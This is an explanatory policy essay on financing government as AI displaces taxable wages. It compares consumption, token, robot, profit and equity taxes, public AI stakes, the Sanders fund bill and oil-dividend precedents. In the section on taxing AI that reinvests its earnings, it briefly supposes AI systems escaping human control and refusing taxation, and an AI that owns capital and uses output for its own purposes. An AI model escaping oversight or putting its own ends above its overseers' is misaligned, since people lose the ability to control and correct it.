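In the first scenario debt is 39 points lower than in the official forecast, but only 2 of those points come from higher revenue relative to GDP. Another 30 come from government spending that grows more slowly than the economy. The remaining 7 are the net effect of a bigger economy, which makes the existing debt relatively smaller, and higher interest rates.

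Spending lags partly because of program rules. For example, Social Security payments to people who have already retired rise with prices, not wages, so a retired teacher could buy as much as before while the working people around her became richer. Dynan and colleagues doubt that politicians would let such gaps keep growing. Over the past few decades, Congress has kept revenue and many kinds of spending fairly stable relative to GDP, so part of the budget improvement may never happen.

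In the last scenario, the economy is 35 percent larger after thirty years than it would otherwise be, about twice the gain in the other three. Yet debt falls no further than in the second and third, because the government taxes capital more lightly than work. Dynan and colleagues assume that the government would collect 15 percent of the extra income if it all went to owners of capital, and 25.9 percent if the richest fifth received it as both wages and investment income. At the higher rate, debt would fall to 81 percent of GDP, well below today's level.

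The 15 percent is a rough estimate based on two very different rates. The Budget Office expects a tax rate of about 6 percent on new equipment that earns no more than the normal return, and about 21 percent on new buildings. Dynan and colleagues use 10 percent for both. For existing assets and profits above the normal return, they combine the corporate tax with a 9 percent tax on shareholders' gains to get 28 percent. They assume that half the income is taxed at each rate, for an average of 19 percent, and then reduce that to 15 percent to allow for tax evasion.

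The difference between 10 and 28 percent is a reason to care whether AI companies earn rents. At 28 percent, the monopolist that replaced the accountant would, together with its shareholders, pay about $25,300, not far short of the $30,000 the government lost. Foreign shareholders and pension funds would pay less. If competition removed the rents, the government would collect very little.

Dynan and colleagues assume that AI adds to existing income, which is the main reason they get a better result for the budget than Price and Suresh. Suppose that workers earn 60 of every 100 in national income and that AI adds another 35, all of it to capital. Labour's share falls from 60 to 44 percent, but nobody's wages have to fall, and a 15 percent tax on the extra 35 brings in 5.25. If the 35 instead came out of wages that had been taxed at 25.9 percent, the government would lose 3.8 by taxing it at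 15 percent. The effect on the budget therefore depends on how much of AI's income is new rather than taken from wages.

Dynan and colleagues' scenarios are also fairly mild. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the Anthropic Institute, models modest, substantial and extreme change by 2030. Its modest scenario adds slightly less than half a percentage point to yearly GDP growth, about what Dynan and colleagues assume in three of their four scenarios.

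### How far would labour's share have to fall?

Some economists think the danger to tax revenue is remote. *AI Is Not Going to Reduce Labor's Share of Income* (2026), from ITIF, a technology-policy think tank in Washington, calculates how far labour's share of income would have to fall before revenue dropped below its starting level. The share would have to fall from 57 percent to about 52 percent in the first year, or to about 21 percent by the tenth. It has mostly stayed between 57 and 64 percent since the 1950s. ITIF considers a fall that large nearly implausible because it expects displaced workers to move into new occupations, as they did after earlier inventions.

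However, ITIF compares revenue in dollars and uses a growth rate of more than 4 percent a year, which includes inflation. A government could buy much less with the same number of dollars ten years later. If the economy grew by 2 percent a year after inflation, then by the same arithmetic revenue would lose purchasing power once labour's share fell below about 39 percent. That would still be an extraordinary change, but much smaller than a fall to 21 percent. The comparison with history is also weaker if AI can do the new jobs as well as the old ones.

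In another respect ITIF is too pessimistic, because it assumes that income moving from workers to owners brings in no tax. It puts the average tax rate on labour at 17 percent. If owners paid the 15 percent that Dynan and colleagues assume, the treasury would lose 2 cents of tax on each dollar that moved to them from an average worker, and about 11 cents if the worker was taxed at 25.9 percent. These rates come from different methods, so the exact gaps mean little, but they suggest that the government could replace most of its revenue from ordinary workers more easily than its revenue from the best-paid ones.

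### The size of the AI companies

OpenAI and Anthropic had combined annualised revenue (usually a recent month's sales multiplied by twelve) of about $100 billion by July 2026, according to Benjamin Todd's *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). That is about 2 percent of the $4.7 trillion in annual federal revenue that ITIF's model starts from. If half of the two companies' sales had been taxable profit, a generous assumption given how much they spend on computing, a 21 percent tax would have raised about $10 billion, or 0.2 percent of federal revenue.

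Taxes on labour bring in roughly two thirds of federal revenue, or $3.1 trillion of ITIF's total. To replace them with a 21 percent corporate tax, the government would need about $15 trillion in additional corporate profit, more than half of American GDP in 2023, the year ITIF used. At double the rate, it would still need about $7.5 trillion.

These companies are growing so fast that their present size is a poor guide to what they might eventually pay. Todd notes that superforecasters, people with a strong record of prediction, had expected the two to reach only $90 billion in revenue by the end of 2026. If their combined revenue doubled every year, it would pass $4.7 trillion in less than six years. Chip makers, data-centre owners and firms that use AI also earn money from it.

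Ordinary economic growth would not close the gap soon. Reason (2026), an American libertarian magazine, calculates that even an optimistic scenario for AI and productivity would bring in only $1 trillion a year in new net revenue by 2036. That would be very useful to a government with large debts, but far too little to replace taxes on people's work.

### Taxing what people buy

In the longer run, the economy might change so much that today's rates and revenues are a poor guide. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, ask which taxes would work best if machines could do essentially all valuable work. In the first of their two stages, people earn little from working but still consume most of what the economy produces. In the second, AI systems use a growing share of output.

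At a tax rate of 30 percent, wages worth 60 percent of output bring in revenue worth 18 percent of output. If wages fall to 10 percent of output, the same rate brings in 3 percent. A government could raise the rate, but people would then work less. Korinek and Lockwood derive the most that it could collect as a share of output:

s / (1 + εs)

Here s is labour's share of output, and ε measures how much less people work when tax lowers their pay. The table assumes ε is 0.5, so a 10 percent cut in take-home pay leads to about 5 percent less work.

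| Labour's share of output (percent) | Revenue at a 30 percent rate (percent of output) | Rate that raises the most (percent) | Most that labour taxes can raise (percent of output) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 18 | 77 | 46 |
| 30 | 9 | 87 | 26 |
| 10 | 3 | 95 | 9.5 |

The tax rate on wages that raises the most revenue goes up because work matters less to the economy. When labour's share of income is 10 percent, a 10 percent fall in hours reduces total pay by only about 1 percent, because labour becomes scarcer and hourly wages rise. But even a government that took 95 percent of all wages would collect less than a third of what the average OECD government collects now.

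These figures are shares of output, which AI might increase enormously. If the economy became six times as large, 3 percent of it would be worth as much as 18 percent is now. *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood* (Weinzierl, 2025) makes this point and notes that labour income might not fall at all in absolute terms. A government could then keep paying for today's services with taxes on wages. But it would struggle if living costs rose along with the economy, or if it had to support millions of people who no longer earned wages.

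Korinek and Lockwood recommend moving the main tax burden to consumption. They show that a steady tax on everything people buy has the same effect as a tax on wages combined with a one-time tax on the wealth people already own. With a 25 percent tax on purchases, a woman who spends $100 in wages and $100 in savings gets goods worth $160. She could buy the same amount if the government instead took 20 percent of her wages and 20 percent of her savings. As wages shrink, the consumption tax keeps raising revenue because it also reaches people who live on their wealth.

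A tax on consumption also doesn't reduce the reward for saving. Someone who invests $100 at 5 percent instead of spending it can buy 5 percent more next year, with or without the tax. A 20 percent tax on investment income would cut that reward to 4 percent. Korinek and Lockwood therefore prefer to tax AI services when households buy them, and to leave the computers and robots that produce them untaxed in the first stage. (Korinek holds an unpaid advisory position at Anthropic, which would benefit from that choice.) They make an exception for rents, which land, radio spectrum and rare minerals might still earn even if AI became cheap.

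A tax on consumption alone would have to be about 37.5 percent to raise what American governments at all levels collect now, because they collect about 25 percent of GDP and consumption is about two thirds of GDP. At such a rate, more people would buy from sellers who evade the tax, or do more for themselves at home. Korinek and Lockwood think governments might then also need some tax on the normal return to capital, despite its effect on saving.

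A consumption tax is still a tax on people, and the treasury would gain when they had more to spend. But the treasury would gain nothing from people who live entirely on public payments. If the government pays a man $1,375 and he spends it all, a 37.5 percent tax on his purchases returns $375, and he gets goods worth $1,000. The government could have paid him $1,000 and charged no tax, with the same result. The net revenue would come from people with wages or wealth of their own, and there might be few of them in an automated economy.

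Korinek and Lockwood assume in their model that the government wants to maximise everyone's welfare and returns the money in equal payments. They show how such a government could finance itself after work declines, but they leave open whether a government that no longer needed most of its citizens would still want to maximise their welfare.

### Taxing AI that reinvests its earnings

A consumption tax also raises too little if households consume only a small share of what the economy produces. This could happen if a few people owned the AI industry, already had everything they wanted to buy, and put nearly all their profits into more machines. If households consumed only a fifth of output, a 37.5 percent tax on their purchases would raise 7.5 percent of output instead of 25 percent.

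Corporate tax might not raise much either. In *The future of tax policy*, a shorter version of their argument, Korinek and Lockwood (2026) suggest that AI systems might eventually run companies by themselves and reinvest most of the surplus, leaving little taxable profit under present rules. A company that earned $50 billion and could immediately deduct $50 billion spent on new data centres would owe no corporate tax that year, even though it had grown much bigger.

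In this second stage, Korinek and Lockwood would tax AI capital directly. They compare the problem to harvesting a tree, since taking too much leaves little to grow and taking too little makes people wait for benefits they could have now. In their model, an AI system owns all the capital and uses some of its output for its own purposes. The government takes a fixed share of the rest each year and gives it to people, who have no other income.

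In the simplest version, the best share to tax equals the rate at which people discount the future, commonly put at about 4 percent a year. A tax at that rate takes much more than 4 percent of profit, because it applies to the AI system's capital as well as to what that capital has earned. Faster growth increases the reward for waiting, but it also makes people richer later, when they will need the extra money less. In this version the two effects cancel out, so the best tax rate does not depend on how productive the AI is.

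The table starts with AI capital worth 100, which grows by 20 percent a year before tax.

| Tax rate (percent) | Revenue in year 1 | Year 10 | Year 20 | Year 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4.8 | 17 | 71 | 291 |
| 11 | 13.2 | 24 | 46 | 89 |
| 20 | 24.0 | 17 | 11 | 7 |

At 20 percent, the government takes slightly more each year than the capital has grown, so its revenue shrinks. At 4 percent, it collects little at first, but by year 30 it collects more than three times as much as it would at 11 percent. Korinek and Lockwood get about 11 percent if they assume that people care less about additional income as they get richer, which makes it better to collect more while people are still fairly poor. Because this modest change in assumptions nearly triples the recommended tax, the 4 percent figure is best treated as an illustration.

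Weinzierl asks why AI systems that had escaped human control would allow anyone to tax them. The model simply assumes that the government can collect. If people remain in charge, he is less worried than Korinek and Lockwood, since most countries already tax profits, dividends and capital gains. He thinks they do so partly to make the economic system seem legitimate, and that this reason would become stronger if the owners of AI grew extremely rich. But those owners would also have far more money to spend on resisting taxes.

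### Countries without AI companies

Most governments could not tax the leading AI companies' profits in this way, because the companies are based elsewhere. Anthropic, which has written policy proposals for the United States, accepts that the right mix of policies in other countries will depend partly on where companies develop the models. Suppose the accountant in the first example worked in Portugal and the AI came from an American company.

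| Change in dollars a year | Portuguese treasury | Portuguese firms and customers | American treasury |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI at a monopoly price | −30,000 | 0 | +18,900 |
| AI at cost | −30,000 | +90,000 | 0 |

The Portuguese treasury loses the tax on wages in both cases. With a monopoly, the profit also goes abroad, and Portugal gains nothing from the lost job because customers pay the same price for the same work. If AI companies compete, the $90,000 stays in Portugal. When customers spend it on things that Portuguese people make, the government can tax those workers' pay. A country that imports AI therefore has good reason to want competition among AI companies, while a country that hosts them might collect more from a monopoly.

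Importing countries can still tax consumption, and most are better prepared for this than the United States, which has no value added tax (VAT). If a Portuguese furniture maker pays for AI designs from California, Portugal refunds the VAT on the designs but charges it on the full price of a chair when a household buys it. The tax covers the value the AI added, wherever the AI company is based.

But Portuguese households need an income to buy chairs, and Portugal needs exports to pay for the AI. The problem would be worst for countries whose main export is work that AI can do. The Philippines, for example, earns foreign currency by answering telephone calls for American companies. If AI answered those calls, the Philippines would lose the workers' taxes and the export earnings, and the savings would go to the American companies, their customers or their AI suppliers. A tax on Filipino consumption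 would not capture any of those savings.

Korinek and Lockwood want governments to coordinate their taxes on digital services, and suggest that the leading AI nations could take the initiative. Those nations would probably write rules that prevent companies from escaping tax or paying it twice, but they have less reason to give poorer countries a share of the profits. A government can instead buy shares in foreign AI companies, as Norway's fund does with foreign companies generally, but Norway had oil money to invest.

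## How could the state collect AI wealth, and whom would it then depend on?

A government funded by shares in AI companies depends on a few boards of directors, while one funded by consumption taxes depends on almost everyone. Suppose it needs $100 billion. It could collect $1,000 from each of 100 million households, or $20 billion from each of five companies. If one of those companies moves its profits abroad, the government loses a fifth of the money. Twenty million households would have to stop paying together to cause the same loss. How a government collects AI wealth therefore affects who can put pressure on it, as well as how much it raises.

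### Taxing what people buy

Under a value added tax, each business charges tax on its sales and reclaims the tax it paid to its suppliers. It therefore wants a receipt for each purchase, which makes it harder for suppliers to hide their sales. The government needs many sellers to cooperate but depends little on any one of them. People can still avoid the tax by paying a builder in cash or doing the work themselves. Korinek and Lockwood suggest that governments might set higher rates on things that are easy to monitor, such as digital services, than on goods that people can sell on a black market.

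Millions of people pay a consumption tax, but they may not feel like taxpayers if shops include it in their prices. Korinek and Lockwood mention a version that people would notice more, which taxes income minus net savings at rates that rise with spending. A woman who earned $100,000 and saved $40,000 would pay tax on $60,000. Korinek and Lockwood suggest this version as a way to make big spenders pay more. It would also give her a yearly tax bill, and the experiment in Kananga suggests that people who face a bill ask more of their government.

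People who live on public payments would have little power under either version. They can't threaten the government by shopping less, because it could pay them less. Only people with their own income or wealth could pressure it this way.

### Taxing tokens

AI services process text in short units called tokens and charge their largest customers by the token, which makes tokens convenient to tax. Irwin and colleagues propose a percentage tax on the price of tokens, which the AI company would owe in the country where the customer is. The company couldn't avoid the tax by running its models in a low-tax country, and countries without AI companies would also collect revenue.

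They would exempt tokens that businesses buy, following Korinek and Lockwood. Otherwise a chip designer, a robot maker and a factory might each pay tax on the AI they used, and the price of the final product would include all three taxes. But with the exemption, a firm that replaced its accountant with AI would pay no token tax, even though the treasury would lose the tax on the accountant's wages. Korinek and Lockwood can accept this because they would also tax most other things that households buy. Without a broad consumption tax like theirs, a token tax would miss much of the money.

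The *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), which Representative Greg Casar and two other Democrats introduced on August 6, is aimed at business use of AI. According to *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026), large AI companies would pay 2 percent of the value of their tokens or 3 percent of their AI revenue, whichever was more. The token tax would be larger only if a company's tokens were worth more than 1.5 times its AI revenue, perhaps because it gave many away. The rates would rise if unemployment went above 5 percent, and the money would create jobs in areas such as construction and child care. The House referred the bill to two committees.

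A 3 percent tax on the roughly $100 billion a year that OpenAI and Anthropic were taking in by July would raise $3 billion. The accountant in the earlier example paid $30,000 a year in tax. If AI did her job at the monopoly price of $100,000, the 3 percent tax would raise $3,000, or $300 if competition cut the price to $10,000.

The tax would have to be 300 percent to recover the full $30,000 from AI sold at cost. The firm would still use the AI, because it would pay $40,000 for work that used to cost $100,000. But the same rate would quadruple the price of every other use of AI, including many that replace nobody and are barely worth their present price. A single rate high enough to recover the $30,000 would therefore be too high for those uses.

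Companies could also avoid buying tokens by downloading an open-weight model and running it on their own computers, which would leave no sale to tax. Under Casar's bill, a company that ran such a model would owe the tax if it used the model to reduce workforce costs (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers*, 2026). This would be hard to apply to a new company that had never employed people to do the work. Irwin and colleagues propose finding companies that run their own models through an international register of advanced chips and monitoring built into the hardware.

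To stop AI companies from under-reporting, Irwin and colleagues want the cloud companies that run the models to count the tokens independently. If the count proved unreliable, the tax office would charge the average for that type of model, an idea they take from how Norway taxes oil. As a last resort, the AI company would have to show an auditor how its model had produced the text. They acknowledge that researchers haven't yet worked out how to do the first two reliably. Some cloud companies also develop AI, so they would be counting the tokens for their own tax bills.

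Much of this counting would be needed only if the tax were a fixed charge per token. If it were a percentage of sales, an auditor could check the sales against invoices and bank records. Irwin and colleagues seem to want the advantages of both. They define the tax as a percentage of the price, but argue that its revenue would hold steady as models became more efficient, because the number of tokens would stay the same. If greater efficiency halved the price of those tokens, however, a percentage tax would bring in half as much.

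Smaller countries would also need the United States to tolerate the tax. When European governments taxed digital services, most of the companies affected were American, and the US government threatened tariffs on countries that refused to drop the taxes. Irwin and colleagues think a group of countries acting together, such as the European Union, would be harder to intimidate.

### Taxing computers and robots

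A government could instead tax the machines. It could charge for computing power, measured by the number of arithmetic operations a data centre performs. Senator Elizabeth Warren has proposed a tax based partly on data centres' energy use, which would be difficult to conceal because electricity companies record how much they supply.

Korinek and Lockwood compare taxing computing power now to taxing steel during the industrial revolution. The tax would discourage companies from building the data centres that make everyone more productive, and companies could build them abroad instead. It would also raise less money when engineers found a way to do the same work with fewer operations, even if the AI replaced just as many people.

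Data centres are attractive to tax because they can't be moved once built. In that respect they resemble the fields and mines whose owners had little bargaining power over kings. But chips become outdated within a few years, and the owner can install the next ones somewhere else. A government that raised the tax after a data centre was built would collect more for a few years and then lose the replacement chips.

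Robot taxes are meant to correct the tax system's bias towards machines. Governments usually tax work more heavily, so a firm may automate a job that a person could do just as cheaply. Bill Gates, who has called for taxes on both tokens and robots, says the present system "nudges you toward replacing people with machines." Some proposals would charge firms that lay off workers after automating, or stop them deducting the cost of the machines from their profits. A layoff charge would favour new firms with no workers to lay off. Both proposals also require a definition of automation, which would clearly cover a warehouse robot but might not cover new scheduling software.

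### Taxing profits and rents

In principle, a government can take a large share of rents without discouraging investment. Korinek and Lockwood describe a cash-flow tax, which lets companies deduct the full cost of an investment at once but not interest payments. Suppose the rate is 50 percent and a company spends 100 on computers that last a year. The deduction saves it 50 in tax, so the treasury has in effect paid for half the computers.

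| What the computers earn | Treasury receives | Investors keep | Investors' return on their 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | Lose everything |
| 105 | 52.5 | 52.5 | 5 percent |
| 200 | 100 | 100 | 100 percent |

Without the tax, investors would put in 100 and earn the same percentage returns. If 5 percent is the normal return, they will still invest when the tax applies. The treasury acts like a partner that owns half of the project but has no vote.

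This works only if the treasury shares the losses as well as the gains. A new company with no profits has no tax bill to reduce, so the treasury would have to send it a cheque for 50, which voters might find hard to accept if the company then failed. Korinek and Lockwood also point out that a high return may be a reward for risk. If ten companies each invest 10, nine fail and the tenth earns 105, the tenth company's profit looks like a large rent, but investors as a group have earned only 5 percent. If the state taxed the winner heavily and gave the losers nothing back, investors would stop funding any of the ten.

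A government that taxes AI profits depends on a few companies to report their profits honestly and keep them in the country, and each company can bargain with it. The usual way to avoid a profits tax is to transfer software and patents to an affiliate in a low-tax country and pay the affiliate to use them. Companies that reinvest everything may also report little taxable profit for years.

### Why own shares?

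A shareholder can gain even while a company is reinvesting. Suppose an AI company is worth $100 billion, puts all its earnings into data centres, and doubles in value every year for five years. It may have paid no corporate tax, but a 5 percent stake would have grown from $5 billion to $160 billion. The government can also acquire the stake before the profits arrive, while citizens can still withhold taxes and labour and influence the terms.

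Korinek and Lockwood describe public shareholdings as a kind of insurance. The shares should become valuable if AI takes over most work, just as wage tax revenue disappears. If AI disappoints, they earn little, but the government still has wages to tax. Buying the shares at the market price is no bargain, because the price already reflects what investors expect. A government that borrows to buy them is also left with the debt if AI disappoints.

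A government can take the shares as a tax instead of buying them. In *An AI Tax Could Be the Great Equalizer America Needs* (2026), Polcz and Bearer-Friend argue that taxing AI would do more than any other policy to make the public a part-owner of it. Senator Bernie Sanders has drafted the most ambitious bill of this kind.

### The Sanders bill

The *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, a U.S. Senate bill that Sanders announced on June 18, 2026, would give the government half of every large AI company. A company with 100 million shares would issue another 100 million to the Treasury. The company would pay no cash, but each existing share would represent half as large a stake in it. If the company later gave an engineer 1,000 new shares, it would owe the Treasury another 1,000. A company that handed over too few shares would have to raise the government's stake to 60 percent.

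The tax would apply to any company with more than $200 million a year in sales from AI models, data centres, computing equipment for AI or advanced robots. This covers chip makers such as Nvidia as well as OpenAI and Anthropic. Companies with other businesses, such as Amazon, would have 90 days to split off their AI work, and the separated companies could not share directors. Axios' *Bernie Sanders unveils AI "tax" plan* (2026) doubts that anyone could separate AI work from the rest of a company's business, and compares it to separating online from offline business in 1998.

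Sanders estimates that the fund would be worth $7 trillion. It could pay out 5 percent of its value each year, or about $350 billion, which he puts at more than $1,000 for every American. The bill says that no payout may require the fund to sell shares, so the money would have to come mainly from company dividends. Since every shareholder receives the same dividend per share, the companies would have to pay out $700 billion in total for the fund to get $350 billion. Many of them are spending heavily on data centres instead, so the government could have little cash to spend from the fund despite its value.

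Axios also asks whether the plan would take money from ordinary people whose pension funds own AI shares. The plan would halve the value of those shares, but each of about 340 million Americans would gain a claim on roughly $20,600 of the public fund. If the companies kept their total value, anyone with less than about $41,000 in AI shares would gain more than they lost, and most people probably own much less. But the companies might well lose value, because investors would expect the government to run them differently.

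A seven-member commission would vote the government's shares. The president would appoint the members with the Senate's consent, choosing from lists drawn up by the leaders of the Senate and House majorities. They would serve five-year terms, and no more than four could belong to one party. The commission would have to publish its votes, and Congress would have to approve the spending of any payout. These rules would keep some control over the money with elected representatives. But a party that held the presidency and both chambers could in time fill four of the seven seats and control half the votes across the AI industry.

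Some critics told The Center Square, a news service, that the tax would drive AI companies abroad. To prevent this, the bill would treat a foreign company that took over an American AI company as American if the old shareholders still owned most of it, or if its managers and at least a quarter of its staff, pay, assets or income remained in the United States. This rule would cover a company that moved only its registered address, but it would do less to stop engineers from founding new companies in another country.

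According to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026), the bill was unlikely to become law while Republicans controlled Congress.

### When the regulator is also an owner

President Trump's administration has considered public stakes too, on a smaller scale. OpenAI has discussed giving the government 5 percent of its shares, worth about $42.6 billion. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wants every leading American developer to contribute the same percentage to a common fund, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly offers the Trump administration a five percent stake*. The talks were still at an early stage in July 2026, and the plan might need an act of Congress. Paying out 5 percent of OpenAI's contribution alone each year would give each American about $6.

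The fund would affect the government's motives more than its budget. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) notes that the government would have a financial interest when deciding whether to limit the release of an OpenAI model. If a safety review delayed a model and reduced the company's value by $20 billion, a government with 5 percent of the shares would lose $1 billion, and one with 50 percent would lose $10 billion. Leddy's *Sanders calls for tax on 'systemically important AI activity,' payable in equity* reports criticism from Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. He argues that a government can't be neutral towards companies it partly owns, since it also buys from them, taxes them and investigates them.

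A profits tax creates some of the same conflict, because the treasury also loses revenue when a safety rule reduces profits. But the tax applies to whichever company makes the profit. If a new rival takes half of OpenAI's customers, the treasury can tax the rival instead, while a government that holds OpenAI shares loses part of its investment. Owning the present leaders gives a government a reason to protect them from competition. Sanders's bill reduces this problem by taking half of every company that passes the $200 million threshold, but the government's shares would still be worth more if customers had to pay high prices.

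Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI mulling giving US gov't a 5% stake in the company* notes that news of the offer came days after Washington delayed one of OpenAI's models, GPT-5.6. The timing makes the offer look like an attempt to buy gentler treatment, but the talks had reportedly been going on for more than a year, so the delay can't have prompted them.

Ownership could also lead to stricter control. SiliconANGLE (2026) suggests that a stake might help the White House regulate AI companies more actively. Sanders says he wants the public to be able to slow AI down. His commission would have to promote worker welfare, public safety, competition and the environment, and its directors could put these aims ahead of the company's profits. With exactly half the votes, the commission could block the other shareholders but not outvote them. It would also know that blocking a profitable model might shrink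 the next payment to every voter.

A government can have power over a company without profiting from it. When Japan's Nippon Steel bought U.S. Steel, the American government received a "golden share", which lets it veto plant closures and certain other decisions. A similar share in an AI company could let the government stop a dangerous release without giving the treasury a stake in the company's share price. Non-voting shares would give the government no say in the company's decisions, but the treasury would still gain from light regulation. Norway mostly avoids this conflict of interest by investing its fund abroad, in companies it doesn't regulate.

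The American government already owns 10 percent of Intel, the chip maker, and has announced about 30 such deals, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI*. It did not ask for new money to get the Intel stake, but received it in return for grants that Congress had approved for another purpose. Kings with their own estates worried people because they had this kind of independence. If officials can acquire income-producing assets without a vote, the legislature loses some of its control over public money.

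### Charging for power and land

Britain can't take half of OpenAI, but it controls things that AI companies want. In *A Piece of the Machine* (2026), Byrne, a member of the British Parliament, proposes a National AI Dividend Fund. This permanent public fund would take a share of the gains when public money, infrastructure, data or other scarce assets helped companies make a profit. He would build it by expanding the country's existing Sovereign AI Fund.

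Electricity is the clearest example. Byrne reports that 315 data-centre projects had applied for grid connections by July, though some applications may be speculative, and that companies such as Microsoft were being offered dates as late as 2033. A company might give up part of its future profits to be connected in 2028 instead. This would be closer to leasing an oilfield than to levying a tax, because the company would be paying for access to something scarce and could refuse the deal.

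Byrne also hopes a public share would make people more willing to accept AI. He cites a poll in which only 7 percent of the British public expected society to share the economic benefits fairly. His essay, published in August, is one politician's proposal, not government policy.

The state could charge a company no more than the extra value it got from building in Britain rather than in France or Ireland. The state would also earn most when grid connections were scarce, so it would have an incentive to limit them even though it is supposed to build more. Households use the same grid, so they might end up paying for the fund through higher electricity bills.

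### What the companies offer

AI companies have proposed several ways to share their gains, but most of the proposals leave the details open. OpenAI describes the ideas in its *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) as "intentionally early and exploratory". One is a Public Wealth Fund that would invest in AI companies and the wider economy and pay the returns to citizens. The Decoder noted that OpenAI doesn't say how to finance the fund. Altman's later offer of 5 percent partly answers that question.

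Anthropic (2026) wants the government to open investment accounts for all Americans, starting with young people and workers whose jobs are most exposed to AI. Shares in AI companies could provide part of the money. The company argues for starting while unemployment is still around 5 percent, because the accounts need time to grow. The accounts would make people richer but give the treasury no income, so the government would still have to tax people. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has suggested a 3 percent tax on revenue from the use of AI models, which is also the starting rate in Casar's later bill.

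A windfall clause is a company's voluntary promise to share its profits if they become extraordinarily large. The company might promise, for example, to give away a fifth of any profit above $1 trillion a year. The promise costs almost nothing today, because few investors expect such profits, and it shouldn't discourage ordinary investment.

A windfall clause may be hard to enforce when the money is due. A company earning $1.5 trillion would owe $100 billion, but it could reinvest more to keep its profit under the threshold, move its business into a new company that had promised nothing, or pay for a very long lawsuit. In North and Weingast's account of the English kings, the state was the powerful party, and lenders knew it might not repay them. A windfall clause is worth most when a government is strong enough to enforce it, but such a government could have taxed the company instead.

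### Running AI itself

Finally, a government could own the models and data centres. Irwin and colleagues mention running AI as a public utility, like a water company, instead of taxing it. A utility that sold AI at cost would lower prices but earn the government nothing. To live on income from AI, the government would have to charge more than cost, and it would then gain from keeping competitors out, as a private monopolist does.

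Nobody could avoid this charge by shifting profits abroad, but customers might switch to foreign or open-weight models unless the government banned those models. A state monopoly might also fall behind private rivals. As the owner, the government would still have to pay for new chips and better models every year.

A government that ran its own AI would no longer need to persuade companies to pay taxes or dividends. It would need engineers, electricity and chips, and the officials who controlled the system would control public income directly. Governments that took over their oil industries in the 1970s gained much the same freedom, and some kept the accounts secret. But most countries don't make advanced chips, so a government with its own AI would usually still depend on foreign suppliers, even if it no longer depended on its citizens.

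## Would paying the money to citizens keep government answerable to them?

A government with plenty of AI revenue could pay all of it to citizens in equal shares and then tax part of it back. Economists first proposed this for oil states. The government could end up with the same budget, but it would have to ask citizens for the money, as governments without oil do.

### The proposal for Nigeria

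Nigeria received about $350 billion from oil in the 35 years to 2000, yet income per person was no higher in 2000 than at the start. Sala-i-Martin and Subramanian (2003), in *Addressing the Natural Resource Curse*, blamed waste and corruption. They proposed that the constitution give every Nigerian a right to an equal share of the oil money, a share they estimated at about 43 percent of average income. The government would eventually receive none of the oil money directly and would have to rely on taxes. They suggested paying only adults, so that parents would not gain by having more children, and raising the payments gradually, so that public services would not lose their funding all at once.

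Oil companies would report separately what they had paid the government, making it harder for officials to understate the total. Anyone who received too little could go to court. This is an advantage over public spending, because people can't easily sue the government for failing to build a clinic. Sala-i-Martin and Subramanian accepted that sending money out and collecting it again has administrative costs, but thought better government would justify them.

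They rejected a savings fund for Nigeria because officials might raid it. Something similar later happened in Chad, which had agreed to put its oil money in a special fund, mostly for development, in return for a World Bank loan for a pipeline. Its parliament then dropped the rule so that the government could spend more on the army and other things. Moss (2011), in *Oil to Cash*, points out that no influential group of Chadians had a stake in the fund, so the government suffered no political consequences. He recommends regular cash payments to everyone, which the state would tax like other income.

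### The same budget, collected in two ways

Suppose AI revenue comes to $10,000 a person, and the state needs $6,000 of it.

| Dollars per person | State keeps what it needs | State pays out everything, then taxes |
|---|---|---|
| Payment to each citizen | 4,000 | 10,000 |
| Tax each citizen pays | 0 | 6,000 |
| Left for the citizen | 4,000 | 4,000 |
| Left for the state | 6,000 | 6,000 |
| Left for the state if parliament approves no tax | 6,000 | 0 |

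The two systems differ only in the last row. A state that keeps the money at source has its $6,000 unless somebody stops it, while a state that pays everything out has nothing until parliament votes for a tax.

Taxing the money back from citizens would also make the state's mistakes easier to see. If officials wasted $1,000 a person and wanted to replace it, they would have to raise the tax rate from 60 to 70 percent, whereas without the tax they could cut the payment from $4,000 to $3,000 and blame a bad year. If AI revenue fell to $8,000 a person, the state would have to persuade parliament to raise the rate to 75 percent, whereas without the tax it could quietly halve the payment to $2,000.

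Gillies (2010), in *Giving Money Away*, considers the size of the payments a serious dilemma for supporters of paying the money to citizens. Small payments are easier to introduce, but they don't make the government depend on taxes. A state that paid out only $4,000 would have no need to tax anyone. Large payments might make it depend on taxes, but few rulers would agree to them. In 2008 Muammar Gaddafi announced that he would hand out nearly all of Libya's oil earnings, but he then backed away.

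The government might not have to pay out the money at all. Gillies describes a proposal by the economist Martin Sandbu in which each citizen gets a statement showing a full share of the revenue and the tax on it, while the taxed part never leaves the state's accounts. In the Kampala experiments, people who heard that a definite share of oil money was theirs became about as demanding as taxpayers, which suggests that such a statement could have some effect. But it would be weaker than a real payment, because if parliament refused to approve the tax, people would still have to get the money out of the government.

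*Direct Redistribution, Taxation, and Accountability in Oil-Rich Economies* (Devarajan, Ehrhart and colleagues, 2011) models people who don't know how much oil money their government has. A woman who can't tell whether it has 50 or 150 doesn't know how much she could gain by monitoring it. If the government pays her 20 and taxes back 10, she at least knows about that 10, so monitoring is a better use of her time. In the paper's simulations, higher taxes make people monitor more, up to a rate of about 20 percent. Beyond that, people have too little money left to spend on monitoring.

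The 20 percent figure depends on the numbers chosen for the model, so it doesn't show that the 60 percent tax in the example would be too high. A bigger problem is that much of the benefit in the model comes from people learning what the government receives. They could learn that from honest public accounts, without any payments or taxes. The model is therefore a better argument for openness than for paying citizens and then taxing them.

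### Alaska's dividend

No country has tried the full proposal, but Alaska has tried half of it. Oil companies paid the state $900 million for drilling rights in 1969, and many residents thought the legislature wasted the money. In 1976 voters amended the constitution to put at least a quarter of oil royalties and similar mineral income into a Permanent Fund. The state can invest the fund's principal but can't spend it.

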